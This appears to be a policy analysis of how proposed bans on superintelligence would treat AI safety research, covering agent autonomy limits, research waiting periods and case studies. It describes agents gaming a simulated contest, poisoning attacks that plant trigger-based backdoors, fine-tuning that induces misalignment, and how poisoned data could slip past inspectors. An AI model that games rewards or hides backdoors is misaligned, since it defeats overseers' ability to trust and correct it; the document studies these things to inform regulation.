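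People also tend to stop approving each step as they gain experience with an agent. Anthropic studied users of its programming agent, Claude Code, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). New users let the agent proceed without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they seem to have switched from approving steps to watching for trouble. If a licence required a person to approve every step, that person might in practice approve them without checking.

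The figure of 430 agents is an estimate of how many copies of DeepSeek-V3 could run on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that could go undeclared under the MIRI draft agreement. At 10% of their peak 16-bit speed, those chips perform 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Each token takes 7.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, so the cluster can produce about 21,000 tokens a second, enough for about 430 copies at 50 tokens a second each.

The number of copies matters because groups of agents can do things that one agent cannot. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay published by Google DeepMind's policy institute, lists better coordination between agents as a route to superintelligence separate from larger models. Groups can also go wrong faster than people can react. Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind researchers placed 100 agents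 in a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a way to get credit for proofs that proved nothing, and others copied it. Some agents reported the cheating, and one proposed a fix to the organisers. The contest collapsed within about half an hour of the discovery, before anyone had read the complaints.

A cap on copies should cover every system working on the same project, since a laboratory could otherwise split a large group into several small ones. Ten copies running ten times as fast can do about as much work as a hundred, so a limit on total tokens per day would also be useful.

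Published scales are meant to combine several of these features into one level. Feng, McDonald and Zhang's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) classifies agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator directs the work, an approver steps in only when the agent asks for a decision, and an observer can do little except watch the agent and stop it. The scale treats autonomy as a design choice separate from a model's ability. This suits licensing well, because a licence could allow a model in one experiment and require special permission to use it in another.

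*Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon et al., 2025) shows how to assign such ratings without running the agent, by inspecting the program that controls it and scoring how much its actions could affect and how much oversight people retain. An inspector could do this before an experiment started. However, the score describes the design, and the Claude Code figures show that the same design can leave people with quite different amounts of control. A regulator would therefore need to compare the rating with logs from the experiment.

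For a first study of agents built on a strong existing model, a cautious licence might allow up to 20 copies on isolated machines, provided that a person reviews them at least every four hours and they cannot start training runs. These numbers are only illustrative, but with limits this specific, the laboratory would know before it began whether its plan complied.

### AI systems that do AI research

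Autonomy matters most when the system under study does AI research, because its results can make later systems more capable. GovAI reports that by August 2026, AI systems were completing 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Because a company can run many copies of a model, full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to a field that now has thousands.

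In 2024, scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western experts, called for a red line against AI systems improving themselves without explicit human approval and assistance. It remains unclear how well a person must understand a change for their approval to be meaningful, since an engineer could formally approve a thousand changes a day without understanding each one.

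In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), rejects a pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but supports a legal speed limit to prevent "full recursive self-improvement". He distinguishes ordinary uses of AI, such as writing code to filter data, from a future in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. To draw a line between them, he proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for any frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities", during which nobody could use it to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the proposal at length.

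If a company finished such a model on 1 March, a 60-day wait would last until 30 April. In the meantime, the company's safety researchers could use the model, while its capabilities researchers would have to keep using an older one. An auditor could check this from access records without deciding how autonomous the new model was. But someone would still have to decide which projects aimed to improve capabilities and whether the new model was significantly better than the old one, which can be judged only after training. A company might also avoid the wait by releasing many small improvements, none significant by itself, unless the law compared each version with the last one that had completed its wait.

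Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter version. For the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at improving future models, according to a statement quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). The company calls this an experiment and may lengthen the wait. It has also postponed the first training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027 (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026).

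Häggström considers the 14-day waiting period hopelessly inadequate. If AI needed six more generations of models to reach a dangerous level, six waits would add up to only 84 days, and the actual delay would be shorter because research continues with the previous model during each wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, took this into account and estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days.

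Lifland estimates that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five. The 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. These figures assume that the rule applies to every small improvement from January 2027, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their rough agreement is weak confirmation. Still, the delays are short because last month's AI is usually almost as useful as this month's, and that reason does not depend on the model's details.

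On the same day as Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of limit, a ceiling on superintelligence that moves in relation to human abilities, according to the Chinese news report *AI巨头同日表态* (凤凰网, 2026). A developer whose model crossed a threshold would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before going further. Unlike a fixed wait, this could hold a dangerous model back indefinitely, but it would depend on the same tests of ability that make Aguirre's tiers hard to apply in advance.

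A waiting period before models may be used for AI research works better with a slowdown than with a ban. If a ban stopped new frontier models, the existing ones would soon complete their wait, and laboratories could then use them without limit. Rules for licensed research would therefore need a lasting restriction. The simplest would prohibit any agent from starting a training run, or changing the code for one, until a named researcher had reviewed and signed the specific proposal. The licence could also cap how many proposals each researcher may approve in a day, so that each one is actually reviewed.

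## Sorting experiments into free, supervised and banned classes

Before a researcher can approve experiments that an agent proposes, the law has to define which experiments are allowed. Limits on computing power and autonomy aren't enough, because people can still find better algorithms in small experiments. Some policy proposals therefore also sort research by subject. Under these, anyone may do harmless research, other kinds need supervision, and the most dangerous kinds are illegal however little computing power they use.

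The MIRI draft agreement has the fullest scheme. Its Article VIII restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or make it harder to verify that countries are complying. It gives four examples:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically cut the computation needed
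- ways of spreading training over many sites so that it escapes monitoring, or of training that evades the FLOP thresholds
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The Coalition Technical Body's Research Controls division would sort all restricted research into two classes, controlled and prohibited. Controlled research may continue, but governments must monitor it and let the division review it. Governments must prevent prohibited research, and nobody may fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it. Scher and colleagues made this list of banned activities long so that a company in one country could not avoid the ban by hiring a researcher in a second to operate chips in a third.

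All other research is free. Article VIII encourages work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks, as long as it does not advance general cognitive capabilities. That condition is hard to apply. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer in 2017 and tested it mainly on machine translation from English into German and French. A regulator could easily have classed the project as an application and left it unrestricted.

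### What the draft leaves to the technical body

Article VIII does not specify which restricted research is controlled and which is prohibited. The Research Controls division would draw that boundary, answer researchers' questions about it, and move it when conditions change. The division would also have to decide how large an improvement counts as "significant". *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a later paper by the draft's lead author, examines how governments could check compliance but leaves open which research they should restrict.

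The draft doesn't list any agent experiments either, as all four of its examples concern training or chips. In their notes, Scher and colleagues say a ban would also need to cover better algorithms for inference, which could include the software that turns a model into an agent. Yet the draft's definition of methods used to create frontier models excludes anything that doesn't change a model's parameters, such as prompting. A laboratory that wrote much better agent software could therefore argue that its work was free, while an official could argue that the work materially advanced towards superintelligence. The drafter would need to choose between these readings.

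A small experiment can also be legal under one article and illegal under another. Article IV lets anyone train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without oversight, but Article VIII's ban on certain research has no minimum size. A team might test a new way of adjusting a model's parameters in a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP, which takes about seven hours on one H100. The run would need no approval, but Article VIII could still prohibit the research, and the team might not know that until it saw how well the method worked.

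Article IX of the draft requires each country to set up a secure way to report and contain accidental discoveries that meet the definition of restricted research. It does not guarantee that researchers who report a discovery will not be punished, so a safety team that stumbled on a faster training method would have a reason to keep quiet.

### The list of approved techniques

Under the draft, a team training a model with less than 10²² FLOP may use any technique that the research restrictions don't cover. For larger runs, it may use only techniques on the AI Technique Whitelist, which the Coalition Technical Body maintains. Inspectors check the training code against the list before these larger runs start.

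The list also helps detect violations. A country might develop a better algorithm in a small secret data centre and then want to use it on the large clusters that inspectors monitor. Scher thinks reviewing the training on those clusters is especially valuable, because an unfamiliar method there would be evidence of prohibited research elsewhere. The review would not catch a country that also did the final training in secret.

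The draft does not say what the list would initially contain or how specific its entries would be. An entry for "reinforcement learning" would permit thousands of variations, including some that nobody has tried. If each entry named one algorithm with its exact settings, a laboratory might need a new entry to make a minor correction.

The 10²² FLOP threshold leaves a lot of room for new methods in post-training. A team could train DeepSeek-V3 on about 45 billion tokens before reaching it, far more than most fine-tuning studies use. The list would mainly affect researchers who train new models from scratch. A model with 8 billion parameters reaches the threshold after about 208 billion tokens, so a team could test a new safety method on a lightly trained model of that size but not on a fully trained one.

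Adding the method to the list would solve that team's problem but would also approve it for every other laboratory. If the method turned out to make models more capable, the technical body would already have approved it for general use. A drafter could avoid this by allowing provisional entries that cover one named experiment and lapse when it ends.

### Exceptions for safety work

Article IV, paragraph 4, lets the technical body authorise exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General considers safe. The United States or China could veto any exception. An exception can allow a run above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, or create a presumption that inspectors will approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

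This makes the draft more flexible than its ceiling suggests, but three gaps would matter to a safety researcher.

The phrase "safety evaluations" most naturally means tests of a finished model, which rarely involve much training. It does not clearly cover an experiment that trains large models from scratch, such as the comparison of models trained with and without dangerous biology data. The technical body could still approve that experiment as an activity it considers safe, but the researchers would depend on its discretion. Naming "safety research that requires training" would give them a firmer basis for applying.

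The paragraph also does not mention the separate ceiling of 10²³ FLOP for post-training. The general power to grant exceptions is probably broad enough to cover that ceiling, but the text should say so explicitly because most safety experiments modify existing models.

Finally, an exception to the ceiling does not waive the other rules. The rule limiting large runs to listed techniques has no safety exemption, and Article VIII does not exempt safety research that significantly improves training. A large run with a new safety method could therefore need an exception to the ceiling, a new entry on the list and a ruling that the research was not prohibited, though a single application could cover all three.

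### Exempting science altogether

The European Union's AI Act, which is already law, takes the opposite approach. Article 2(6), as the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service, but not testing in real-world conditions.

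The reason for the exemption, according to *Recital 25* of the Act's preamble on artificialintelligenceact.eu, is that the law should respect freedom of science and not undermine research. Under the same recital, any other AI system remains subject to the Act even when researchers use it in their work, and research should follow recognised ethical standards.

Researchers can also lose the exemption unintentionally. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that a model combined with a user interface counts as an AI system, and that a website demonstration can too. A university group that puts its experimental chatbot online for visitors might therefore take on duties it would not have if the chatbot stayed in the laboratory.

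Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, describes it as an open question whether the Act applies to AI systems that a company uses only internally. GPT-4, for example, was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release. The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. Pistillo concludes that the Act arguably covers internal use, unless the company developed and deployed the system solely for scientific research, but arguably does not cover testing before internal use.

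On that reading, a company that used its new model for both legal work and research could not claim the exemption, while one that built a model only for AI research would have a much better claim. This distinction may be acceptable in a law that mostly regulates products. But under a ban on superintelligence, the same wording would exempt the system that worries the ban's supporters most, an AI that helps build a stronger successor.

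A drafter could still borrow the words "sole purpose", since they stop a company from calling its flagship product an experiment. But the exemption would need to depend on both the researchers' purpose and what the research is likely to produce.

### One authorised laboratory

Other proposals avoid sorting most dangerous experiments by letting only one institution do them. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes an international laboratory with a monopoly on advanced AI. Training above a threshold (the paper suggests 10²⁴ FLOP) would be illegal everywhere else. *Taking control* (2023) combines the same institution with national limits on computing power, and proposes that the United States and Britain introduce these limits first.

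MAGIC would start with models at about the level of GPT-4 and try to build equally capable ones that are provably safe. It would slowly move on to more capable models if it succeeded, or stop and wait for a breakthrough if it failed. Its sensitive computers would have no connection to outside networks, and its scientists would work in separate groups under strict secrecy agreements.

Outside researchers would work on fundamental problems, such as understanding how models compute their answers and proving limits on what models can do. Hausenloy and colleagues also mention a version in which outsiders could use MAGIC's computing power remotely while the operators monitored them.

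*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes something similar but restricts everyone else more. Its draft treaty would ban developing, possessing or using AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, including models that already exist. A university could not keep a copy of DeepSeek-V3, even to test its safety. Anyone developing or using a system at or above 10²¹ FLOP (about the scale of GPT-2) would have to follow safeguards such as risk assessments and outside audits.

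Countries would also promise to negotiate the creation of an international agency to research how to control powerful AI. The treaty does not create the agency itself, so if the negotiations took a long time, there might be nobody who could legally study the strongest models.

Restricting large training runs to a single laboratory, MAGIC, is easier to enforce than banning a class of research. An inspector who finds a large run anywhere else knows it is illegal without reading the code or guessing what the researchers will learn. But the rule only works for experiments that need large runs. A small team outside MAGIC could still look for better algorithms, and Hausenloy and colleagues would respond by lowering the computing threshold over time.

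The larger drawback is the harm to safety research. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that centralising the work could be inefficient and that a variety of groups would probably make faster progress. They suggest that a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, might be a compromise, though it would be somewhat less secure. The MIRI draft's controlled class would let many more groups take part, but officials would need to supervise all of them.

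### How biologists sorted experiments in 1976

American biologists have worked under a detailed classification of this kind. In the early 1970s, they learned to join DNA from different organisms and put it into bacteria, and some worried about creating new diseases. At a 1975 conference in Asilomar, California, scientists agreed on voluntary guidelines. Scher and colleagues cite these as evidence that researchers may accept prohibitions on their own work when they are unsure they can contain a new danger.

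In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines that banned several kinds of experiment outright, including those that used DNA from the most dangerous disease-causing organisms, used genes for powerful toxins, or deliberately released altered organisms into the environment. The guidelines also banned cultures of more than 10 litres if the DNA was known to make a harmful product, unless officials granted an exception.

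The guidelines set two kinds of containment for permitted experiments. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory following good practice, to P4, a sealed facility like those used for the deadliest viruses. Biological containment ran from EK1, a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, to EK3, a weakened strain that animal tests had shown could not survive outside the laboratory. Experiments with random fragments of primate DNA required P3 with EK3, or P4 with EK2. Those with DNA from harmless bacteria that already exchanged genes with *E. coli* required only P1 and EK1.

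A biologist could classify an experiment before starting it, because the class depended on where the DNA came from and which organism would receive it. Under Article VIII, the class depends mostly on the experiment's results, so a researcher has to predict whether a new method will significantly improve general-purpose AI, which is often what the experiment is meant to find out.

AI rules could copy the biologists' approach by classifying experiments by their ingredients. An official can check in advance which model a team will start from, whether an agent will have internet access and whether it may change training code. A sealed room can contain a bacterium, but containment is less helpful when the danger lies in what the researchers learn, because they can remember a better training algorithm after they leave.

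The NIH guidelines were also easier to enforce than a general ban would be. Laboratories that received NIH money had to follow them or risk losing the money, while private companies complied voluntarily. Most advanced AI research takes place in companies that do not depend on public grants.

### Agent experiments under the proposals

The table applies three sets of proposals, none of which is in force, to six experiments with agents. "Stated" means that a text contains the rule, and "inferred" means that the result follows only from the text's general wording.

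| Experiment | MIRI draft agreement | Miotti's treaty and MAGIC | ControlAI's British brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing an existing model on an isolated machine | Inferred: free, since nobody trains a model or develops a new method | Stated (Miotti): illegal for models above 10²⁴ FLOP, safeguards from 10²¹ | Inferred: allowed with a safety case |
| Training a small agent with a deliberately bad goal, at 10¹⁹ FLOP | Stated: no approval for the run. Inferred: free if the method is already known | Inferred: free, because the run is far below either threshold | Inferred: allowed if the team can show that the agent is too weak to do harm |
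| Testing whether an agent can copy itself to another machine | No specific rule | No specific rule | Stated: ban on escape. Inferred: a test inside a sealed network might be allowed |
| Letting many agents interact | No limit on numbers. Stated: clusters above 16 H100-equivalents need monitoring | No limit on numbers | No limit on numbers |
| Having an agent improve training methods | Inferred: restricted if the gain for general-purpose AI is significant | Inferred: reserved for MAGIC if the research is advanced. No rule in Miotti's treaty | Stated: banned |
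| Giving an agent open internet access | No specific rule | Inferred: ruled out on MAGIC's isolated systems. No specific rule elsewhere | Stated: the regulator may forbid it, even if the laboratory has permission |

The MIRI draft has no specific rule for self-copying or internet access because it classifies research by how much it advances AI. An experiment in which an agent tries to copy itself may do nothing to help researchers improve training, but it could do damage if it went wrong. The draft's definition of dangerous AI activities might cover an extreme case, but it concerns the risk that someone creates superintelligence, not the risk that an experiment escapes control.

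Above 10²² FLOP, the Coalition Technical Body could pause training in the bad-goal experiment. A team that trains an agent to deceive people expects to see worrying behaviour, so it would want the approval to list which behaviour should not stop the run.

An agent that improves training methods is the clearest case for restriction. Miotti's treaty defines "algorithmic improvement", but none of its articles limits research that aims at one. Article VIII of the MIRI draft would restrict this research whether a person or an agent did it, because it describes only the research.

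Under the EU AI Act, a laboratory could carry out most of these experiments under the research exclusions. Giving an agent access to the open internet is less clearly covered, because letting it deal with real websites and people could count as testing in real-world conditions. The Sanders-Casar bill's ban on possession might make several of these experiments illegal from the start.

A drafter could classify the missing cases by asking what people might learn from an experiment and, separately, what the system might do while running. Isolated tests of existing models and small agents with bad goals could be free. Self-copying tests and large groups of agents could require supervision and a sealed network, while internet access could require supervision and limits on what the agent may send. Having an agent improve general training methods could remain banned unless the regulator approved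 a specific safety purpose. Other assignments are possible, but these depend on facts that a laboratory knows before it starts.

### When safety research also makes AI more capable

Some research, including work in MAGIC's own programme, is hard to classify because it can make AI systems both easier to control and more capable. One way to make a system easier to control is to get the same performance from a smaller neural network. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that if such a technique became public, someone could apply it to the largest models and make them much more capable. They therefore propose that experts examine MAGIC's results before MAGIC shares them, even with researchers in member countries.

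The MIRI draft's controlled class partly addresses this by letting officials monitor this research without having to classify it as safe or dangerous. Scher and colleagues expect the restrictions to be somewhat broad within AI but hope they will do little harm to other fields. They accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea but consider it necessary here.

How much the restrictions would slow safety research depends partly on whether researchers need stronger models to do it. If capable AI systems could do much of the safety work, a ban would delay that help as well as the danger. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone should rely on such help, because early systems might be unable to solve the hardest problems, and systems strong enough to solve them might already be untrustworthy. Neither side has strong evidence about systems that do not exist yet. A controlled class is useful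 in either case, but it helps safety research only if the officials approve experiments reasonably often.

### Researchers who mislabel their work

A company can also describe a prohibited project as something else. It might register research on general reasoning as medical diagnosis and test the new method on hospital records. Dean and Larsen's plan to limit capabilities research has the same problem, but a mistake under their plan means some lost computing time, while a mistake under Article VIII could allow a prohibited discovery or send an honest researcher to prison.

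Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with research restrictions, several of which would make false labels harder to maintain. Laboratories could register their plans before starting. This would mainly prevent accidental violations, but it would also stop laboratories from using accident as an excuse. If a laboratory did prohibited work after registering, either officials had misclassified the plan or the laboratory had deliberately bypassed the process.

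Inspectors could also work inside the companies full time, as they have at American nuclear power plants since 1978. AI tools could read a laboratory's code and experiment logs and report only possible violations, which would protect trade secrets better than a human reader would. Someone would still have to make sure that the tools received all the code and that nobody could trick them. A cheaper measure is to have at least five employees from different divisions sign regular statements that no prohibited research is taking place. Scher thinks this would do little against a highly competent adversary, but it would make a secret project harder to hide from colleagues.

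When agents do the research, inspectors could monitor the inference. Software would examine what people ask the agents, which tools the agents use and what they produce, and flag signs of prohibited work. AI companies already use similar software to catch other misuse. However, users can disguise their requests, and an agent can run on a small cluster that nobody monitors. Scher therefore considers secret data centres the hardest problem, especially if AI systems become good at AI research before an agreement starts. Until AI systems can do that research well, a secret project needs human experts as well as chips, and there are probably only tens of thousands of suitable people.

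Scher guesses that a criminal ban would reduce the total effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, mostly because people and investors usually obey the law. Scher calls the figure speculative. If it is roughly right, the ban would slow progress a great deal even if some experiments were misclassified, although a single unusual discovery could still get through.

### Free speech in the United States

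Article VIII would oblige the United States to stop people from publishing and teaching prohibited research. The First Amendment's protection of free speech makes that difficult, and courts do not let treaties override constitutional rights.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, distinguish between licensing AI models and classifying research as secret. They expect courts to treat a ban on publishing classified AI research as a "classic prior restraint", meaning a government restriction that stops speech before it happens. Courts presume such restraints are unconstitutional, so the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

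An AI paper would rarely meet that test. Ten discoveries that each cut training computation by 20% would together cut it by almost 90%, which could seriously weaken a compute ceiling. But it would be hard to show that any one of the ten papers was an immediate threat. A paper with complete instructions for building a superintelligence might qualify, if a judge could recognise the instructions as such.

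Computer code has some protection too. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required him to get a government licence before publishing an encryption program called Snuffle. A federal district court agreed in 1996 that software could be a form of speech. Mark and Scher note that the case never reached the Supreme Court and is not binding precedent. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind AI models but not the models' parameters. Research in a company may get less protection than research in a university.

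The main precedent in the government's favour is nuclear secrecy. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapons design is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. In 1979 the government sued a magazine, *The Progressive*, to stop an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. A judge temporarily blocked publication, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the law was constitutional. The government would find it harder to justify secrecy for AI research, because much of it is already public and has many peaceful uses.

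Licensing is more likely to survive a legal challenge. Mark and Scher think courts would probably uphold a government approval system for AI models that gave developers fair procedures, even if the First Amendment applied. Congress would need to pass a new law, because an agency could not assume such broad powers on its own, and the agency's usual procedures might be too slow for AI. By the same logic, restricting who may run a training experiment is legally safer than restricting who may describe it.

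This affects which remedies for mislabelling an American law could use. Registering experiments and inspecting training code mainly regulate what laboratories do. Reviewing papers before publication, which Scher also suggests, is much closer to the kind of restraint courts distrust. The government has more freedom to restrict people who have agreed to secrecy. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writings for review. A licence could require the same promise in return for access to restricted models, although a court might treat a private laboratory differently from an intelligence agency.

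Scher and colleagues suggest that countries could begin by restricting the publication and funding of dangerous research. In the United States, it would be easier to start with funding, because the government can decline to pay for research without forbidding anyone to discuss it. A statute that prohibited the experiments but not the papers would also be easier to defend than Article VIII as written. Under such a statute, the government could punish a laboratory for running a prohibited experiment but might be unable to stop it from publishing the result.

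## Taking real safety experiments through the rules

Researchers have already published many experiments of the kind these rules would cover, so a drafter can test a proposed limit by checking how it would have applied to them. Four kinds of work cover much of the range: poisoning a model's training data, fine-tuning small models until they misbehave, comparing successive versions of a large commercial model, and testing a new frontier model before its release. How the MIRI draft agreement and the Sanders-Casar bill would treat each kind has to be inferred from their wording.

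### How a training run gets approved

The MIRI draft leaves training runs below 10²² FLOP alone. Between there and the ceiling of 10²⁴, Article IV, paragraph 2, requires the following steps:

1. Before the run starts, the country where it will take place reports it to the Coalition Technical Body. The report includes all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. The technical body can ask for further documents and can refuse the run if its staff do not get enough access to the data.
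2. The technical body approves in advance a set of small changes that the team may make during training. The team reports any that it makes.
3. American and Chinese inspectors at the training facility check that the code uses only approved techniques. Both must consent in writing, and either can refuse or demand changes.
4. During the run, the technical body may monitor the training and ask for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model at different stages, including the finished one.
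5. If the monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour, the technical body can pause the run, or a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe.

Laboratories get some protection in return. Inspectors may not take data or storage devices out of the building, and the technical body's staff may see the data only under supervision, with a log kept of what they open. However, the technical body passes information about declared runs to the American and Chinese governments, which could deter a team that wants to study a security flaw.

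Article IV sets no deadline for the inspectors and does not require them to give reasons. A British university could have its own government's support and still wait indefinitely for a signature from an American or Chinese inspector. The article also appears to require separate consent for each run, although researchers often repeat runs to check that a result was not a fluke. A drafter could fix both problems by setting a time limit and letting one application cover a series of runs.

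### Poisoned training data

Language models learn from enormous amounts of web text, which anyone can add to. An attacker could publish text that plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model sees a particular trigger phrase. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many documents such an attack would take.

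The team trained 72 models from scratch and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text of each. Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The intended backdoor was harmless. The model would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

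| Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP per run | Runs | Approval under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6 to 24 billion | 2 × 10¹⁹ to 9 × 10¹⁹ | 27 | No |
| 2 billion | 20 to 80 billion | 2 × 10²⁰ to 1 × 10²¹ | 27 | No |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 6 × 10²¹ | 9 | No |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 2 × 10²² | 9 | Yes |

The FLOP figures come from the standard formula of six operations per parameter per token. Nine of the 72 runs exceed the approval threshold, but they account for nearly three-quarters of the total 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

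The inspectors would probably approve those nine, since the training method is ordinary and only the data is unusual. But the draft's definition of AI methods includes data curation and data generation, so an inspector might treat the poisoning as a technique that needs its own entry on the approved list. An entry for "data altered for security tests" would prevent that dispute.

The team could also have stayed below the threshold without losing much. At the same 20 tokens per parameter, a model of about 9 billion parameters needs just under 10²² FLOP. So does a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 128 billion tokens, about half the amount in the study. Souly and colleagues trained their two smaller model sizes on half and double the usual data, and the attack worked about equally well. Under the MIRI draft's ceiling, a team could extend the study to about 91 billion parameters, seven times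 the size of its largest model.

Later experiments in the same paper needed far less computation because the team started from a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Three hundred training steps of about two million tokens each take roughly 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

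These results also point to a weakness in the first approval step. The inspectors would receive all the training data, but 260 billion tokens is about a terabyte of text. If an average document has 1,000 tokens, the 250 poisoned documents are hidden among 260 million. An inspector who read 10,000 documents at random would have about a 1% chance of finding one. The review can confirm what an honest team declares, but it would be unlikely to catch a team that deliberately hid something in the data.

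The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill would not affect the study. Its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is about 500 times the largest run.

### Small models that researchers train to misbehave

In many safety studies, researchers fine-tune an existing model on examples of one narrow kind of bad behaviour and then check what else has changed. In 2025, several teams found that this training can cause other bad behaviour too. A model trained to give reckless financial advice, for instance, may also give hostile answers to unrelated questions. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced this effect in a model with only 500 million parameters.

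In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed how harmless-looking data can bring out such damage. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on examples of an assistant gaming the test that scored its work, each with an instruction that openly asked it to cheat. Developers use such instructions so that the model associates the cheating with the request and behaves well when the request is absent.

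With these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time when given the cheating instruction, about the same as before training. The team then replaced four-fifths of the examples with the model's own honest answers under a normal instruction, and the rate with the cheating instruction rose to 15.7%. Without it, the rate stayed at its original level.

An experiment with number lists shows the effect more clearly. The team had a model write 5,000 lists of numbers after instructing it to answer only in German. The lists contained no German, and every request for a list came from a user called Michael. A second model trained on these lists never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 ordinary lists for users with other names to the training data, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the user was called Michael. Clarke and colleagues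 suggest that without the ordinary lists for contrast, nothing in the training data shows whether the German goes with the name or with the task of writing lists.

At about 150 tokens per example, ten passes over all 105,000 lists take roughly 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or five hours on one H100. About 1,300 runs of this size would together reach the MIRI draft's approval threshold, but the draft does not require runs to be added together. The research restrictions in Article VIII would probably not apply either, because the study does not look for a way to make models more capable.

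However, the study depends on the draft's exemption for older models. Qwen3-8B has few parameters, but Alibaba trained it on about 36 trillion tokens. That takes about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so nobody could train a new one under the ceiling. Miotti's treaty would ban possessing any model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, making this five-hour experiment illegal.

An inspector who tested the 5,000 suspicious lists by training a model on them would conclude they were harmless. A team could then ask to add clean data partway through a run, which sounds like the kind of small change the technical body would approve in advance. To catch this, inspectors would have to test both the finished mixture and the finished model with many different prompts.

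### Whether the bill's ban on deception covers these models

Read literally, the Sanders-Casar bill's ban on systems able to deceive humans covers a model that a team has trained to deceive people for a safety test. It also covers the same model before that training, because almost any current chatbot can write a convincing lie if asked. Whether the ban covers the backdoored models is less clear, because a model that produces gibberish after a trigger isn't deceiving anyone.

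A defence lawyer could argue for a narrower reading. The bill bans characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence, and an 8-billion-parameter model's ability to lie is very unlikely to do that. American courts also tend to resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in favour of the accused. But a laboratory would still have to guess how capable a model may be before its lying counts as a banned characteristic. Violations carry up to 20 years in prison, so most university lawyers would advise against the experiment.

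The sponsors' descriptions of the bill do not settle the matter. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes a statement from Sanders's office that the bill would outlaw systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands". But Sanders and Casar's summary lists this among the abilities whose removal the new agency would supervise. The reports also differ on whether the bill would allow systems that can modify their own functions. Roll Call lists this ability among the banned characteristics, but Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* that the section-by-section summary treats it as a warning sign.

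The sponsors probably do not want to stop safety research. Cappelletti reports that their supporters include a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group. But their summary has no research exemption, and the sponsors' intentions would not bind a prosecutor.

A short exemption could let a laboratory train or keep a model with a listed characteristic for safety research, provided that the model stays on isolated machines and the laboratory registers it. If the exemption also had a size limit, 10²⁴ FLOP would be too low, because it would exclude Qwen3-8B. A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would match the bill's pause and cover most open models researchers use for this work.

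### Successive versions of o3

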